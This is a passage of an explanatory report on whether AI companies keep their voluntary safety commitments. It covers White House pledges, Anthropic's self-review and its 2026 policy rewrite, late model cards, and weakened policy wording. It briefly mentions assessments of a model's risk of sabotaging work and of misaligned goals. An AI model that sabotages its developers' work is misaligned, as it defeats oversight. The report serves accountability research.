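Amodei wants legislation to require both audits and embedded evaluators. A legal requirement would matter most after a critical report, because a company that had invited its inspectors voluntarily could decline to invite them back.

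## Whether companies keep to their policies

A grade for a policy measures a company's promises, and the company may break or exceed them. GAO's grades for governments have the same limit. When Yim presented the criteria in 2004, he described national strategies as starting points whose value would depend on how agencies carried them out.

Stelling and colleagues warn that their scores will be too low for a company with careful staff but a sparse policy, and too high for one that writes detailed promises and ignores them. Outsiders can't tell which kind of company they are looking at without an independent audit. Public scorecards may also encourage companies to make strong promises for the sake of their reputation.

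Promises are also easier to make when a company doesn't expect to have to keep them soon. On 24 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the company that scored best was outside the five that had the most capable models. Companies outside that group may write better policies, but they also face less pressure to act on them.

### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed, for example, to protect model weights, report publicly on what their models can do, and attack their own models to find weaknesses. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. These commitments are much less detailed than a safety policy, but they are old enough for researchers to check whether the companies kept them.

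*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers independently answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80% and Google 77%. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%.

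The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only the first figure fits their other results. Each company was graded on three questions and none met all three, so the five that scored above zero could have earned at most 10 of the 48 available points, or 21%.

A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and companies have good reasons not to describe their security in detail. Still, at least one company could publicly answer yes to each security question, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

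High scores can mislead too. The average score for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models automatically got full credit. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers also excluded press reports and leaks, even though the public learned from them that OpenAI's safety team had received less computing power than it was promised.

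The study also cannot show that the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they have a commercial reason to advertise. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams, and no company met the standard for helping citizens understand the technology. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they have done about each part of a commitment, perhaps six months after making it. In that report, a company could also explain what it would have done without the commitment.

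The promises were so vague that the researchers had to write their own test for each one. They couldn't find a clear standard for "advancing privacy", for instance. Safety policies have the same problem wherever they rely on words such as "appropriate".

### Anthropic's review of its first year

In October 2024, Anthropic published a review of how well it had followed the first version of its policy. It reported four shortfalls:

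- The latest round of tests finished three days after the three-month deadline.
- Staff had replaced the tasks specified for testing a model's autonomy, although one reading of the policy required a formal amendment first.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
- The tests in one area weren't designed to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy mentioned for further scaling.

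The late tests mattered least, although their description was the simplest. Anthropic used the three extra days to improve the tests, and the delay was small for a three-month schedule.

The weak test methods were potentially more serious. Suppose a model solves a difficult laboratory problem on 10% of its attempts. It will usually fail if a tester asks once, but someone who asks ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one correct answer. A company that tries each problem only once could therefore conclude that a model is much less dangerous than it is. Anthropic thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, and it had disclosed the limitations in its internal report on the model.

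Anthropic concluded that all four shortfalls posed minimal risk. That may be right, but the company was judging its own work. An auditor would want someone who hadn't run the tests to repeat a sample of them with the missing techniques.

In three of the four cases, Anthropic responded at least partly by changing the rule. It extended the testing interval to six months, clarified the wording on autonomy tests, and replaced the fixed margin with informal estimates because it didn't know how to measure the margin reliably. In the fourth case, weak test methods, it changed its practice by tracking the gaps. Each new rule may be an improvement, and a company shouldn't keep a requirement that makes its tests worse. But if a company usually adjusts its rules to match what it did, its compliance record will improve even if its conduct doesn't.

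The review is still more useful than no review. Anthropic disclosed specific failures that outsiders would have struggled to discover, and readers can dispute its view of how much those failures mattered.

### Missing and late safety reports

Companies often publish a system card, also called a model card, when they release a model, and outsiders can easily check whether it exists.

xAI committed in its draft framework to share the results of its evaluations, yet released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card. An adviser to the company, Dan Hendrycks, replied that it had tested the model for dangerous abilities, and xAI published a card in August. xAI's draft had also included specific capability thresholds, which the final version in August left out. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

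Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model didn't need a separate one because it wasn't a frontier model.

Google and OpenAI both relied on a definition. OpenAI's current framework, published the day after it released GPT-4.1, promises test results only for "major deployments", so OpenAI could have made the same argument under it. The version of Google DeepMind's framework that SaferAI graded didn't promise to publish test results. Google therefore didn't break its safety policy by reporting late, while xAI, which had promised more, looked worse. A company that promises very little can easily comply, which is one reason to read its compliance record together with its policy's grade.

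### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Most risk management in the AI industry is still voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). A company can therefore usually escape a promise by rewriting its policy before it has to keep the promise. Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite is the most disputed example.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) allowed the company to use temporary measures if a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. These measures had to give the same level of assurance, and could include blocking some of the model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network. If they weren't enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use or delete the weights. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security safeguards were in place.

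A footnote said Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The first version of the policy made an exception only for an "extreme emergency", and Anthropic greatly broadened the exception in the second.

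The table compares version 2.2 with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which keeps the structure that version 3.0 introduced.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Temporary substitutes; otherwise withdraw or delete the model and pause training | Delay required only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| Models that can do an entry-level researcher's job | A written case that risks from misaligned goals are acceptable | No separate threshold |
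| Theft of weights by states | Protection required at the higher threshold for automated research | Protection recommended for the whole industry |
| Cyberattacks | Continuing assessment | No longer listed |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | No longer listed |
| Security staff | Expected to be roughly 5–10% of employees under ASL-3 | No figure |
| When the board and trust learn of a decision | Before the company goes ahead with deployment | Promptly after executives approve a Risk Report |
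| Possible breaches of the policy | Will periodically publish information | "May" tell the public about confirmed breaches with a material safety risk |
| Published risk assessments | Summaries when a model is deployed | Regular reports covering all public models and some internal ones |

The change in the last row is an improvement, and Anthropic did not lower its existing safeguards. The changes mainly affect what it must do as models become more dangerous. The less visible changes to the board's role and to the publication of breaches also make it harder for others to notice if the company breaks its policy.

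### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic credited the old policy with several successes. Having to meet the ASL-3 standard had pushed the company to build better filters against weapons questions, and it had activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

It also described what had gone wrong. Anthropic had hoped that a model's crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the results were too ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but this didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

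Governments had also moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped, and the later safeguards looked very hard for one company to build. RAND considers its highest security level, meant to stop the most capable attackers, "currently not possible". Anthropic could have kept its promise by defining the later safeguards to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy. It instead changed the promise openly, before its models reached the levels that would require those safeguards.

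An auditor would welcome this account, since few organisations explain so plainly why a plan didn't work. But Anthropic's current policy describes the old one as committing the company to acceptable risk "without regard to" what other developers did, and omits the footnote that let Anthropic take careless competitors into account. The old promise was therefore weaker, and the change somewhat smaller, than the company now suggests.

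### Did Anthropic break a promise?

The blogger thezvi argues that Anthropic abandoned many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. People had relied on those promises when making important decisions. In his view, the old safety levels were useful to outsiders because they constrained the company, or at least forced it to admit that it wasn't keeping its commitments.

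thezvi also objects to what replaced them. The new policy often asks for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, and Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong enough. He thinks a company can always persuade itself if the release matters enough. He also worries that Anthropic will lose the practical ability to pause, because no rule now makes it prepare to do so.

Anthropic had always reserved the right to amend its policy, and version 2.2 required the company to publish changes before they took effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on February 24, the day the company announced it, so people had almost no time to object or to reconsider decisions based on the old version. The current policy explicitly allows publication on the day a change takes effect.

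Anthropic's right to amend its policy doesn't fully answer its critics. In version 2.2, Anthropic called the policy "a public commitment" and put the exception for competitors in a footnote. Williams and Freund think Anthropic gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding and failed to correct people who believed it. A company that benefits when others treat its promise as firm owes them a better explanation when the promise turns out to be flexible, even if the company followed its procedure for changing it.

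Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the change fairly positively, after first reacting negatively. They describe three options. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused when necessary, perhaps falling behind its competitors. It could have kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that its contribution to the danger was small. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third option because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow.

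That argument is convincing only if Anthropic wouldn't have paused. Williams and Freund already thought a pause unlikely, but the company's decision in November to delay training its next model shows that it can accept a short delay without an agreement among competitors. A longer pause would hurt the company much more, so the old promise may still have been unrealistic. But the November delay suggests that Anthropic could have kept a limited version of the promise, such as a delay of a few weeks while an outsider reviews the safeguards.

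Dropping the promise also didn't remove the temptation that Williams and Freund describe. Anthropic can still justify a release by arguing that it adds little risk, though the board and the trust must now approve the release if that argument plays a major role.

Anthropic's record is also limited evidence of how it will act in the future. It cautiously put the ASL-3 safeguards in place when it wasn't certain that its models had crossed the threshold. But by its own account, those safeguards were affordable. It changed the policy before the much more expensive ones were required, so nobody knows whether it would have put those in place too.

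### Changes with less explanation

Anthropic argued for its main change in public, but Stelling and colleagues found other cases in which companies weakened their wording without clear justification. They tracked two companies that revised their policies during the study: xAI between February and August 2025, and Google DeepMind between versions 2.0 and 3.0.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording |
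|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Safety cases "will be updated" through red-teaming and new threat models | Safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | AI research speeds up substantially, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | AI research speeds up substantially from "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | Two cyber thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
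| xAI | Outside experts test the company's safeguards | The company "may" give outside experts unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | Notify law enforcement immediately | "May" notify law enforcement |

Some of these changes could be sensible. Anthropic has found it hard to apply its own threshold for doubled progress, and Google DeepMind may have removed its example of a doubled rate for a similar reason. A company may also improve its internal procedures while simplifying the public text. But if a company doesn't explain a change, readers can't tell whether it learned something or wanted more freedom.

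The timing of a revision can make it harder to judge whether a company has kept to its policy. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. It gave a reason, but narrowing a standard just before having to meet it invites the suspicion that the company couldn't have met the old one.

### What an auditor would ask of a revision

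An auditor would want a company that revises its policy to log every important change, give the reasons for each, and report what it had not achieved under the old version. The last is the easiest to leave out, because if the company removes an unmet goal, a reader who sees only the new text won't know that the goal existed.

In its log, Anthropic explains about a dozen changes for version 2.0, but for version 3.0 it only describes a comprehensive rewrite and links to the announcement. In that announcement, Anthropic explains its main reasons well but doesn't say why it dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy or why it weakened its promise to publish information about possible breaches.

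The next table shows how a fuller entry might look for one change in version 3.0, the removal of the lower threshold for automated research.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did the old policy require? | A written case that misalignment risks were acceptable, once a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work |
| How close was the company? | On February 10, 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but said this was becoming difficult to establish with confidence |
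| What had it done? | Published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised when it launched Claude Opus 4.5 |
| What changed? | Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and the duty attached to it |
| What replaced them? | Regular Risk Reports, and a recommendation that all developers make a strong argument for safety at a higher threshold |
| Why? | The announcement discusses ambiguous thresholds in general, but not this one |

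This entry shows that a duty disappeared just as it seemed likely to apply, which an auditor would expect the company to explain. It doesn't show that Anthropic broke its policy. The sabotage report probably served much of the same purpose as the written case would have, and the company published it without waiting for certainty.

The auditor would also compare a new policy with both the oldest version and the previous one, because a series of small, reasonable changes can add up to a large one. If companies published revisions 30 days before they took effect, staff and outside experts could point out missing explanations in time to fix them. Companies could make an exception for urgent changes that strengthen safeguards.

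OpenAI will soon have a chance to do this with its rewritten Preparedness Framework. It could publish the old and new wording side by side, with a list of the promises in the 2025 version that it had not kept when it decided to replace them.
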